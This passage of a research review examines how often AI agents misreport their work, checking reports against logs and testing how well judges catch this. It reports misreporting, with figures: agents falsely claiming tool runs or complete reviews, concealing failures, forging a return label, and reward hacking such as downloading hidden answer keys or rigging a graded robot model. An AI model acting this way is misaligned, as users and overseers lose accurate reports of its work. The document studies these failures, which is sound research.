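Every rate in the study is based on the number of replies a grader flagged, and even a very accurate grader can distort the rate when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 honest replies would add about 100 false alarms per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier releases. They acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect but don't report their error rates.

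Comparing the two models limits how many of the flags for lying about tools could be false alarms. The grader flagged only 65 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies, so it can't have raised more than 65 false alarms on that model. If it raised false alarms at the same rate on GPT-5.4, at least 140 of the 207 flags were genuine. This estimate doesn't hold if GPT-5.4's writing confuses the grader more. The comparison also can't set a limit for misrepresenting completion, because the two models' rates are almost the same and false alarms could make up any share of both.

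Graders can also miss cases. A grader needs the text of a page to notice that a model misquoted it. Sheahan and Carroll's graders received the tool calls and the final reply even when they didn't receive the chain of thought, but neither paper specifies how much of the tools' output the graders received. Graders also depend on the chain of thought to reveal what the model is doing, so they have less evidence when a model makes up a search result and its reasoning shows no sign of it. Williams and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem if future models reason less legibly, skip steps or learn to hide their intent.

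The sample leaves out much of the work in which tools matter most. It includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI train on their conversations, and it excludes temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software built on OpenAI's models, and Codex. Misreporting might be more common in the excluded work, because an agent that edits files for an hour has more to report than a chatbot that runs one search. It might also be less common, because faulty code often fails visibly.

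Outsiders can't easily fill this gap with public data. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to agents, including all four in the table. Forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of WildChat's conversations contain no more than two user messages.

### Whether the raters are to blame

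Insofar as the graders are right, the study shows that deployed models misreport their tool use at a measurable rate. It doesn't test whether raters' limited view of the models' actions caused this. Williams and colleagues don't describe what annotators or LLM graders saw while OpenAI trained these models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ in many ways, and nobody varied what raters saw while holding the rest constant.

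The changes between the two models also don't fit one simple explanation. Lying about tools tripled and calculator hacking roughly tripled, while claims of background work halved. Confirmation hacking, in which the model asks needless questions instead of doing the task, fell from 45.0 to 17.6. The booking assistant did something similar when it asked for more details after the tool had failed. If hidden tool calls caused all of these behaviors, one might expect their rates to move together, unless OpenAI had acted against only some of them.

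OpenAI could test part of the causal explanation with data it probably already has. Some users in the sample will have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, though the study doesn't report these ratings. If users rated the flagged replies as highly as similar honest ones, or higher, that would show that they miss false claims about tool use and that training on their ratings would reward such claims. If they rated them lower, the cause would more likely be something else.

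A year earlier, people outside OpenAI had proposed several causes for similar behaviour in o3, one of the company's reasoning models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 without giving it a tool for running code. Transluce's *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) reported that o3 often claimed to have run Python code anyway. When users questioned these claims, o3 defended them with invented details, in one case claiming that it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

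Some of Transluce's proposed causes concern rewards. Training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no credit for admitting that it can't do a task. A model that often had a code tool in training might also keep writing as if it had one. Another proposed cause, unrelated to raters, is that o3's earlier reasoning was removed from its input before it answered a follow-up question. When asked how it had arrived at a number, the model had no record of what it did, so it may have made up a plausible account. Transluce couldn't test these ideas on OpenAI's training process.

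Halstead and Westover suggest that these false claims may come from training with a reward model that has a limited view. OpenAI trained its o-series models with a method called deliberative alignment. In the first phase, the model learns from examples of reasoning that follow OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. In the second, a reward model scores its outputs for how well they follow a particular rule, without seeing the chain of thought. The reward model can't check whether the reasoning supports what the output claims, so a false account of the work could score as well as a true one. This closely matches the theory of raters who see only part of the work, but it remains a hypothesis. When Halstead and Westover removed a prompt's comment implying that the number 6340427 is prime, the model's responses tended to become more truthful. This shows that the wording of a request affects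 this kind of lying, but not how the lying first arose.

### Newer models and agents

For later models, OpenAI has extended the simulation to the coding tasks that its own employees give to Codex. These tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4-based judge compared real and simulated records in pairs. With all of these aids, it mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without them.

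They used about 120,000 such tasks to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues mention in passing that unexpected tool failures, like the one the booking assistant faced, often bring out misaligned behaviour. For that reason, they wanted the simulation to reproduce failures from the original task.

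When developers release a model, they publish a system card describing its abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes problems from a simulation of this kind. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in that release, decided to change an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. A colleague reading the draft would see that statement without the work that was supposed to support it.

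On 17 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models hid mistakes or made up data, along with a framework for reporting future incidents (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). These cases show that the behaviour continues in newer models, but six incidents can't establish a rate.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for more severe misalignment with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover many kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how much false claims about tools fell, if at all. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A grader that relies on a model's reasoning will flag fewer problems when the reasoning reveals less, so part of the drop could come from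 problems the graders missed. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

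## Agents' reports compared with their logs

Researchers can check an agent's final message against the log of its tool calls and their results, without relying on the model's chain of thought. If the agent reports that all the tests passed, the log should contain a test run with no failures. In 2026, several groups outside OpenAI made such comparisons for agents that edit files, run commands and use apps. OpenAI's traffic study largely left out these kinds of tasks.

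### Checking one claim

A checker picks one statement from the message, works out what the log would have to contain for it to be true, and looks for that entry. The log may support the statement, contradict it, or leave it unverifiable.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one conversation, an agent ran the linter Biome, which checks code for mistakes and untidy formatting. The agent's command kept only the lines of output containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean."

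To support that claim, the log would need to contain Biome's full output with no errors, or some other sign that the code had passed. The surviving line shows only that Biome checked 236 files and changed none of them. A linter can find an error and leave it for the developer to fix. The agent had also successfully run a build and a check of the program's translations, but neither could show whether the code passed the linter. The log therefore neither supported nor contradicted "All clean" when the agent wrote its report. Later validation found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary line alongside errors.

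Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the evidence contradicts it or if it clearly goes beyond what the records establish. "All clean" went beyond the records, so it would have been unfaithful even if the code had been perfect. They leave a claim unresolved when the evidence is unavailable or can't establish the state of the work. This separates two kinds of claim that can both be called "unverifiable", those the agent had no basis for and those the researchers can't check because they lack records the agent may have had.

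As in the CUDA example, the agent's own command kept any errors out of the log. The agent couldn't see them either, so comparing its report with the log can't show whether it was careless or evasive.

Some labels also depend on how much a checker infers. In another conversation, an agent reported that installing a package had generated a file called package-lock.json. The agent never looked for the file, but the installation had succeeded, and installing a package normally creates this file. The human annotators accepted the claim, but the team's automated checker flagged it.

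### How often the reports are wrong

To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and got 435 usable work reports, at most one per session. One author annotated the reports and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The sessions come from public code repositories whose developers had opted in to logging, so they may not represent company work. The 37% may also be too low for this sample, because reports with only unresolved claims count as having no unfaithful ones.

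Real sessions differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to compare models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead gave 12 models the same five file reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. The tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers broke no tools and withheld no files, and each task's files were short enough for every proprietary model to take in at once. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

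A program counted a file as touched if the tool results contained at least one line that appears only in that file. This standard is lenient because an agent can meet it without reading most of the file. If an agent missed any files, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of missed files and classified what the agent had disclosed.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
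|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The percentages therefore don't apply to agent work in general.

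Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested agents on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and music apps. They made 477 variants of 257 tasks, and each variant added a pressure, such as an order from an authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. An honest response was always possible. Nine models attempted the tasks, with up to 60 turns for each task. Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged every trajectory three times, first extracting the agent's claims and observations and then deciding whether the agent had materially misled the user. It could not treat a tool result as known to the agent until the turn after the agent received it.

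Like Lang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues define deception by behaviour rather than intent. The judge reached a clear verdict on 4,080 runs and found 424 of them, or about 10%, deceptive. Rates ranged from 0 of 472 runs for Claude Opus 5 to 114 of 459 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra had only 7 deceptive runs out of 405, but another 72 of its runs produced no clear verdict, so its low rate is less certain than it looks.

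Three models appear in both sets of experiments:

| Model | Misleading file reviews, share of all runs | Deceptive reports in app tasks, share of clear verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% (40 runs) | 25% |

The models rank in the same order, but the rates are far apart. One likely reason is that failures in the app tasks often produce an error message or a refused request that the agent can see, whereas nothing alerts an agent when it skips one of many files, so a model that reports every error it receives can still overstate how much it read. The figures are also far higher than in ordinary traffic, where OpenAI's graders flagged one reply in 390 for misrepresenting completion, but many of those replies involved no long task to report on.

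### False statements, omissions and claims broader than the evidence

A misleading report can contain a false statement, leave something out, or overstate a true result, and each requires a different check. A checker can find a false statement by comparing it with the log. An omission leaves no sentence to compare, so the checker has to work out from the request and the log what the user needed to know. When an agent overstates a result, the log contains real evidence, and the checker has to notice that the evidence supports only part of the claim.

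In the app tasks, the judge settled on a type of deception for 414 deceptive runs. Of these, 343 (83%) were falsification, meaning the agent made an explicit claim that the log contradicts. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query limit without deleting a single email, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. Another 69 were concealment, meaning the agent left out an important fact that it already knew. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs a user wanted to a playlist but gave up on the requested removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the job complete and reported only the additions. The remaining two were equivocation, meaning the agent used evasive wording about a known problem.

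Checking only for false statements would give the wrong impression of some models. Only 8 of Grok-4.6's 82 incomplete file reviews contained a false claim of full coverage, the lowest rate of any model, but another 54 didn't mention the gap. Of Claude Opus 5's 61 incomplete reviews, 36 contained a false claim of full coverage and the other 25 disclosed the gap. Grok-4.6 therefore looks much more honest than Opus 5 on false claims alone, but a larger share of its incomplete reviews was misleading (76% against 59%).

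Agents also leave out problems they have noticed. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on routine data tasks in a workspace with a security flaw. A monitor outside the agent's environment helped to confirm that the flaw had caused untrusted code to run in 62 of 90 trials. The agent showed some awareness of the risk in 46 of those 62 trials but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports, so in at least 33 trials it left this awareness out of its report. The researchers counted any recorded suspicion as awareness, so these agents did not necessarily know that the code had run. In three of the 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent records showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

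In a second set of SWE-chat cases, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded or corrected. In 69% of them, the agent overstated its success, claiming more than the evidence supported. Another 13% misreported observations, 12% gave faulty technical explanations, and 8% credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version. Some claims fit more than one category.

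Many of these agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but had sent it to the wrong repository. Another reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version. A third tested a plugin in a 19-millisecond run with a stand-in for the real application and told the user that it should start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt. A rater who skimmed any of these logs would have found passing checks, so showing raters the log may not help much unless they also work out what each check covered.

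### What users notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues studied complaints instead of logs. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and used a language model to search them for failures in delegated work. The search found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. Of these instances, 679 (10.3%) were execution misrepresentation, in which the agent gave a false account of what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported otherwise.

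The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to misreport a task. The posts are also self-selected. People are more likely to write about a failure that was unusual, expensive or infuriating. They usually notice a runaway agent because of the delay or the bill, but they may never discover that an agent falsely claimed to have checked a file, and then they can't complain about it. But users who catch a false report may be especially keen to post about it, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

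Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of failures to 73 regular users of agents to test whether complaints matched users' experience. How often a type of failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Participants also tended to judge more serious types harder to notice, and they considered execution misrepresentation both serious and hard to notice.

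Similar caution applies to Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, which Smyth and colleagues cite. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 23% of the misalignment episodes it found, but the analysis relied on developers correcting the agent or pushing back.

When users catch a misreport, their reactions could count against the agent in training. Yang and colleagues found that 40% of the user messages they examined in SWE-chat conversations about disputed claims expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. Broken software may explain part of that difference. Users took a median of three more turns to deal with a disputed claim. But if a user clicks thumbs up before discovering the problem, the rating does not reflect it, as with the shoppers who rated a chatbot before learning about their purchase.

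### What a reader of the final message would believe

None of these studies showed people only the agent's final messages and asked them what the agent had done, so the studies don't directly measure how often the messages would mislead a rater.

The file reviews allow an estimate of how often a rater would be wrong if they trusted every report and took silence about gaps to mean that there were none. In 988 of the 1,140 reviews, the agent either touched every file or missed some without admitting it. The rater would consider all 988 complete and be wrong about 622, which is 63% of them and 55% of all the reviews. These figures depend on people interpreting the reports as the LLM judge did. They also pool easy and hard tasks, and models that behave very differently.

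A rater who knew these odds would be harder to fool but might still reward the wrong reports. The chance that a review covered every file is 37% if its report admits no gap and zero if it admits one. A rater who cares mainly about coverage will therefore prefer reports that admit nothing, unless they value candour enough to make up the difference. Knowing how much to trust a report didn't solve the problem in the extended CUDA example either.

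Checking agents' results instead of their messages might not reward candour either. Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each task and recorded which ones the agents reported. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and agents that admitted gaps missed 77%, the most of any group. A script that scored only the defects found would therefore have given the honest reports the lowest average mark, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. By admitting gaps, these agents still warned readers that there might be more defects to find, but the score would not capture that.

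The SWE-chat figure is harder to convert into an error rate for raters, because one unfaithful claim in an otherwise true report may mislead the reader about a detail or about the whole outcome. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. The user noticed the jump, and the work itself was sound.

### Honest error or learned habit

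A report can differ from the log because the agent made a mistake. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe what looks like such a mistake. An agent booking flights on a website clicked the "Pay" button. The tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed, but the agent only waited, and then wrote that it could see a message confirming payment. A later snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then entered both flights in a calendar as confirmed and told the user that the booking was complete. This looks like a mistake because an agent that was only trying to impress the user had little need to include the imaginary message in its running account of the task, though the calendar entries would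 also have made a false story more convincing.

Smyth and colleagues found something similar when they asked a model to sign off on a single proof that contained a faulty step. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the step correctly without noting any change. They suggest the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was written. In these runs, the model also certified that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none.

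Agents can pass on other agents' mistakes too. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers required or prohibited the use of subagents, helper agents that do part of the work and report back. Requiring them cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. The main agent may lack information about which files its subagents skipped. Misleading reviews still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

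Carelessness explains other results less well. In the file reviews, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent might lose count after reading 230 of 240 files, but is unlikely to after reading 20. Baek and colleagues also describe an agent that noted it couldn't read an employee handbook or attach it to a welcome email. Two steps later, it sent the email, which said the handbook was attached. The agent could have lost track of its note, but the note was recent.

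Honest mistakes should also sometimes make an agent report less work than it did. The file reviews can't show whether that happens, because the judge never assessed reports from runs that touched every file. An easy test would be to count how many of those reports wrongly say that files were missed. If agents often overstate their coverage but rarely understate it, random error is a poor explanation for the overstatements.

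One of the app tasks gives some evidence about what rewards might favour. A user asked the agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote a text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for task completion. Zhang and colleagues did not train on that score, but doing so would have favoured the agent that forged the label.

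According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Because OpenAI trained o3, its explanation carries more weight than outsiders' guesses, but it concerns only one model from 2025. OpenAI also reported reducing the problem by rewarding o3 for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still produced misleading reports in 94% of the file reviews they left incomplete.

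Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could cause overclaiming, though they did not test whether it does. In the first, raters can't tell finished work from a convincing summary, so they reward the summary. In the second, the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports. It could then learn to claim completion rather than to complete the work, and the difference would not show until it met a longer or more tedious task after release. In the second case, raters who read the full logs would give the same ratings, because the reports would be accurate.

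## Experiments on judges who are shown more or less

If raters reward false reports only because they can't see the log, showing them the log should improve their ratings. Several research groups published relevant experiments in 2026. They call raters "judges", and most of their judges are LLM graders, because a researcher can cheaply run the same grader many times with different evidence. Their studies of people are narrower and mainly measure how much people agree about an agent's work when they can see a record of it.

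### People with the record in front of them

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, tested whether agents can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, using four versions of each task. In a task about a $50,000 invoice, one version uses alarming words such as "inject" and "fabricated" but is allowed because the invoice stays in an isolated test environment. Another politely asks the agent to prepare records for an audit, but is fraud because it involves uploading an altered ledger to the company's real financial system.

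Human annotators saw the instructions, the available tools and the agent's running record of each attempt. They scored each attempt from 0 to 3 on helpfulness and on the risk of its tool calls. When several annotators scored the same attempt, their risk scores were identical 91.5% of the time, but their helpfulness scores only 49.6%.

Annotators' helpfulness scores were within one point of each other only 68.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that neighbouring scores often reflect how strict an annotator is, not a different verdict, but this can't explain most of the disagreement, because the other 31.8% of the time the scores were at least two points apart. The benchmark counts a 2 or 3 as a pass, so annotators whose scores are that far apart always disagree about whether the agent passed. If annotators made mistakes independently, each would have to be wrong about a fifth of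 the time to produce that much disagreement.

Helpfulness is harder to score than risk. To score risk, an annotator looks for a dangerous call among those the agent successfully made. To score helpfulness, the annotator has to decide what the agent should have achieved, and in the forbidden versions a refusal counts as helpful. The risk scores may also agree partly because most attempts were safe. In 14 of the 17 systems tested, more than 90% of attempts passed the benchmark's risk test, and annotators who rate nearly every attempt as safe will usually agree.

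In the same study, an LLM judge's helpfulness scores were within one point of a human score in 91.0% of comparisons. This makes the judge look more consistent than the people, but the measure counts a 1 from the judge and a 2 from a person as agreement, even though only the 2 is a pass. Two people can also each be within one point of the judge and still be two points apart.

People agree more when they have a more specific question and more time. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, reviewed mistakes that LLM judges had flagged in the work of customer support and coding agents. For each one, they decided whether the mistake was real and correctly explained. On 15 trajectories that all three reviewed, their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

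Reviewing each trajectory took 20 to 30 minutes, even though the reviewers only checked what a judge had already flagged. At 20 minutes per trajectory, the shopping experiment's 10,000 comparisons, each between two trajectories, would take people about 6,700 hours. The reviewers also saw only trajectories with at least one flag, so the study measures how often the judges' flags were correct but not how many mistakes the judges missed.

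The strongest judge agreed with the reviewers about the location of a mistake about 88% of the time, and about the reasoning about 65% of the time. The judges saw a trajectory only up to the step in question, while the reviewers could also read what happened afterwards. In one example, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step too early, and seeing the later steps might have corrected that judgment. Pisupati and colleagues restricted the judges on purpose, to imitate a monitor that has to react while the agent is still working.

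### The final screen and the list of actions

Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, withheld evidence from an LLM judge more directly. They began with 166 hours of recordings of people using desktop software. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then matched each recording with its partner's instruction to create failures that look like finished work. In one case, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting the logo as requested.

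A judge decides whether a recording satisfies an instruction. People made the recordings, so there is no agent commentary or final message to influence the verdict. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good recordings the judge accepts and the share of bad ones it rejects. A judge that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 50%.

A judge scored 49.1% when shown the instruction and only the final screenshot. It scored 57.7% when shown the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots. In that second case, it accepted two thirds of the bad recordings. Nine models judged the benchmark's hardest recordings with the instruction, the actions and the screenshots. Seven scored above 60%, and the best scored 77.6%. The two tests used different selections of recordings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the missing screenshots mattered a great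 deal.

A user who opens only the finished spreadsheet is in a similar position to the judge with the final screenshot, while one who reads an activity record that lists actions but not their results is closer to the judge without screenshots. Both comparisons probably exaggerate the users' difficulty. Lù and colleagues designed the failures to look complete, and most of the tasks involve two programs, so the last screenshot may not show the relevant program. Many real failures, such as an empty row in a spreadsheet, are visible in the result.

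### Letting the judge look again

When judges received everything at once, the researchers reduced each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels to save space and, for some models, combined four screenshots into one image. In another arrangement, the judge worked as an agent that received the location of the files and used tools to search the action list and open the screenshots it selected. Eight models judged the 528 hardest recordings both ways.

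| Model | Balanced accuracy, everything at once | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Screenshots opened per recording, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
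| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

(The last column is an average over the whole benchmark. Scores can fall below 50% because an invalid answer counts as an error.)

Four models improved with tools and four got worse. A likely reason is that a judge with tools can open any part of the recording but usually opens very little of it. The median recording has 121 steps, each with a screenshot, and Gemma 4 31B opened an average of one. It had access to more detail than before but saw far less of the recording. Users with a full activity record may also see little of it if they open only one or two entries.

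The number of screenshots opened can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 and barely improved. The software that connects a model to its tools also matters. On the same recordings, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% with one such program and 51.2% with another. Lù and colleagues therefore caution that their comparison changes the whole setup at once, so they can't attribute a gain or loss to any one part, such as the choice of screenshots or their resolution.

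Even the best judges had trouble with unrequested side effects, where the person in the recording achieved the goal but also did something costly or risky. GPT-5.5 with tools correctly identified 78% of the failures to achieve the main goal and 73% of the harmless misunderstandings, but only 24% of the side effects. No other judge with tools identified more than about 12% of the side effects. (A judge that rejected a recording but named the wrong type of failure was counted as wrong, so judges may have rejected many more of the recordings with side effects than these figures show.) Claude Opus 4.7 accepted one recording in which a status update went to a channel that reaches the company's whole staff, although the recording contained evidence of this.

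Checking for side effects is harder than checking for a result, because the judge has to review every step and compare it with what the user wanted, rather than just look for the expected update. Comparing the system before and after the task can narrow that review. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pairs its LLM judges with a check of this kind, which compares the changes in a set of simulated apps with the changes the task should have produced. Someone has to specify the right changes in advance, which a benchmark designer can do but a user with a new request usually hasn't done.

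### What the log leaves out

An agent's log can also lack information a judge needs. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, studied reward hacking on benchmarks, where the reward is the score. In two runs, the agent got full marks on a task that required it to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. In one run, it built a program that did this from the supplied files. In the other, it found the task's public code repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format.

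The log of the second run shows the download, but the judge has to recognize the file as the answer key. In other cases, the log shows what the agent tried to do without showing whether it worked. On a task based on the game Civilization VI, an agent that couldn't write to a protected folder used the program that controls its sandbox to put an answer there. The upload succeeded, but the grading program later rejected the answer and scored it zero.

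Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, the agent's trajectory and the benchmark's score for 40 sampled runs, and asked whether each run contained reward hacking. The model judged each run three times and was right 36.4% of the time on average. When its three judgments were combined by majority vote, it missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The sample is small, so the judge may not be much worse than chance, but it was too inaccurate to use as a detector.

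BenchShield adds host-side records, which come from the computer that runs the benchmark and which the agent can't edit. They show, for example, which files entered the scoring process and where the score came from. With these records, the system reached a verdict on 126 of 144 test runs and was correct on 96% of them. It certified none of the 60 deliberate exploits as clean. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as errors, its accuracy is 84%.

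The comparison between 36% and 96% doesn't isolate the value of the host-side records, as the researchers say it does, because too much else differs. The two tests used different runs, and many of the 144 were staged, with clean runs that followed the benchmark's own reference solution and exploits that replayed recorded ones. BenchShield also uses an analysis of the task's files and six specialized LLM auditors, while the other judge had a single prompt. The host-side records probably helped, since they contain information that the log lacks, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

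In two of the researchers' cases, the deciding evidence came from outside the host-side records. In one, an agent had to write a program that generates movements for a simulated two-legged robot. The program also rewrote the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which would let almost any movement pass. This change would happen when the grading program ran the agent's file, after the agent had finished, so the agent never edited the description itself. An LLM auditor caught the trick from the submitted program, its revision history and a statement of the task's purpose, without receiving the rest of the log.

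This fits the results from the desktop recordings. A judge can do well with a little relevant evidence and a specific question, but can miss what is in a long log when the question is general. Choosing the evidence takes work, though, and BenchShield's full analysis costs $5 to $10 per run, compared with about $0.40 per recording for GPT-5.5 in AgentHorizon.

### The agent's own words

Judges can also be given more text from the agent, most obviously its chain of thought. However, Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts from public chats were only somewhat less accurate when the graders did not see the chain of thought.

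That is weak evidence about whether individual verdicts got worse. In Williams and colleagues' method, the same grader labels the simulated and the real replies, so a grader that misses half of the false claims in both sets would still forecast well. Measuring what the chain of thought adds would require comparing graders with and without it against labels known to be right.

Showing a judge more of the agent's text can also make the judge less accurate. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's narration of its work can make LLM judges more likely to accept tasks that the agent failed. Screenshots, tool results and host-side records are safer additions because the agent doesn't write them. It can still influence what they contain, as the assistant in the CUDA example does when it discards its error messages.

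Researchers have less evidence on how well judges notice specific false entries in a log. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a way to test this. A program damages a copy of a correct trajectory, for instance by inserting an invented tool call, altering an argument or changing the result a tool returned. The judge then compares the copy with the original. No person has to label them, because the original is better by construction. Another test pads the copy with repeated steps to see whether the judge prefers the longer log.

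The paper defines nine such tests for trajectories but reports no results for them. Its results come from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared ordinary text answers with versions that a program had damaged in similar ways. In English, the model preferred the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time when it chose one. Its verdict also changed on 37% of the items when the two answers swapped places, even though the swap added no information. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten original answers per language. To measure how extra evidence affects such a judge, a researcher would first have to average out the effect of answer order, which could otherwise hide the effect of the evidence.

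### When a judge's mistakes would change what a model learns

None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts it collected. Their error rates can still show roughly what training would reward. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts, and the reward is 1 if the judge accepts an attempt and 0 otherwise. If the judge accepts a share a of successes and a share f of failures, the average reward is

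f + (a − f) × s

As long as a is larger than f, an agent that succeeds more often earns more reward. The judge's mistakes multiply the difference in reward by a − f, so training needs more ratings, but they don't reverse it. This factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is about 0.62 for GPT-5.5 with tools, 0.37 for the same model given everything at once, and roughly zero for the judge that saw only the final screenshot, whose ratings would teach the agent almost nothing about whether it had done the task.

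Judges with similar balanced accuracy can still produce different training data. Some developers keep only the attempts a judge accepts and train the model to imitate them. Suppose an agent succeeds on one attempt in five. On AgentHorizon's hardest recordings, GPT-5.5 with tools accepted 72% of the successes and 10% of the failures, so about 36% of the attempts it accepted would be failures. Qwen 3.6 27B, given everything at once, accepted 94% of the successes and 38.5% of the failures. Its balanced accuracy is only about three points lower, but about 62% of the attempts it accepted would be failures. These recordings are unusually hard to judge, and an agent's ordinary failures should be easier to spot. Even so, Lù and colleagues note that in an earlier benchmark of 1,302 web-agent trajectories, more than 30% of the trajectories accepted by each judge tested were failures.

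The formula assumes that the judge accepts every kind of failure equally often. If it doesn't, training can favour the kind it accepts most. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts when it works carefully. With GPT-5.5's error rates, its average reward would be about 0.35. A shortcut that never succeeds would earn more if the judge accepted it more than 35% of the time. This could happen even if the judge's average error rate were low, because the shortcut might be rare in the test data and become common only after the agent learned it in training. Side effects are a plausible example of a failure that training could favour, since judges so often fail to identify them and an agent that takes an extra risky step may finish more tasks.

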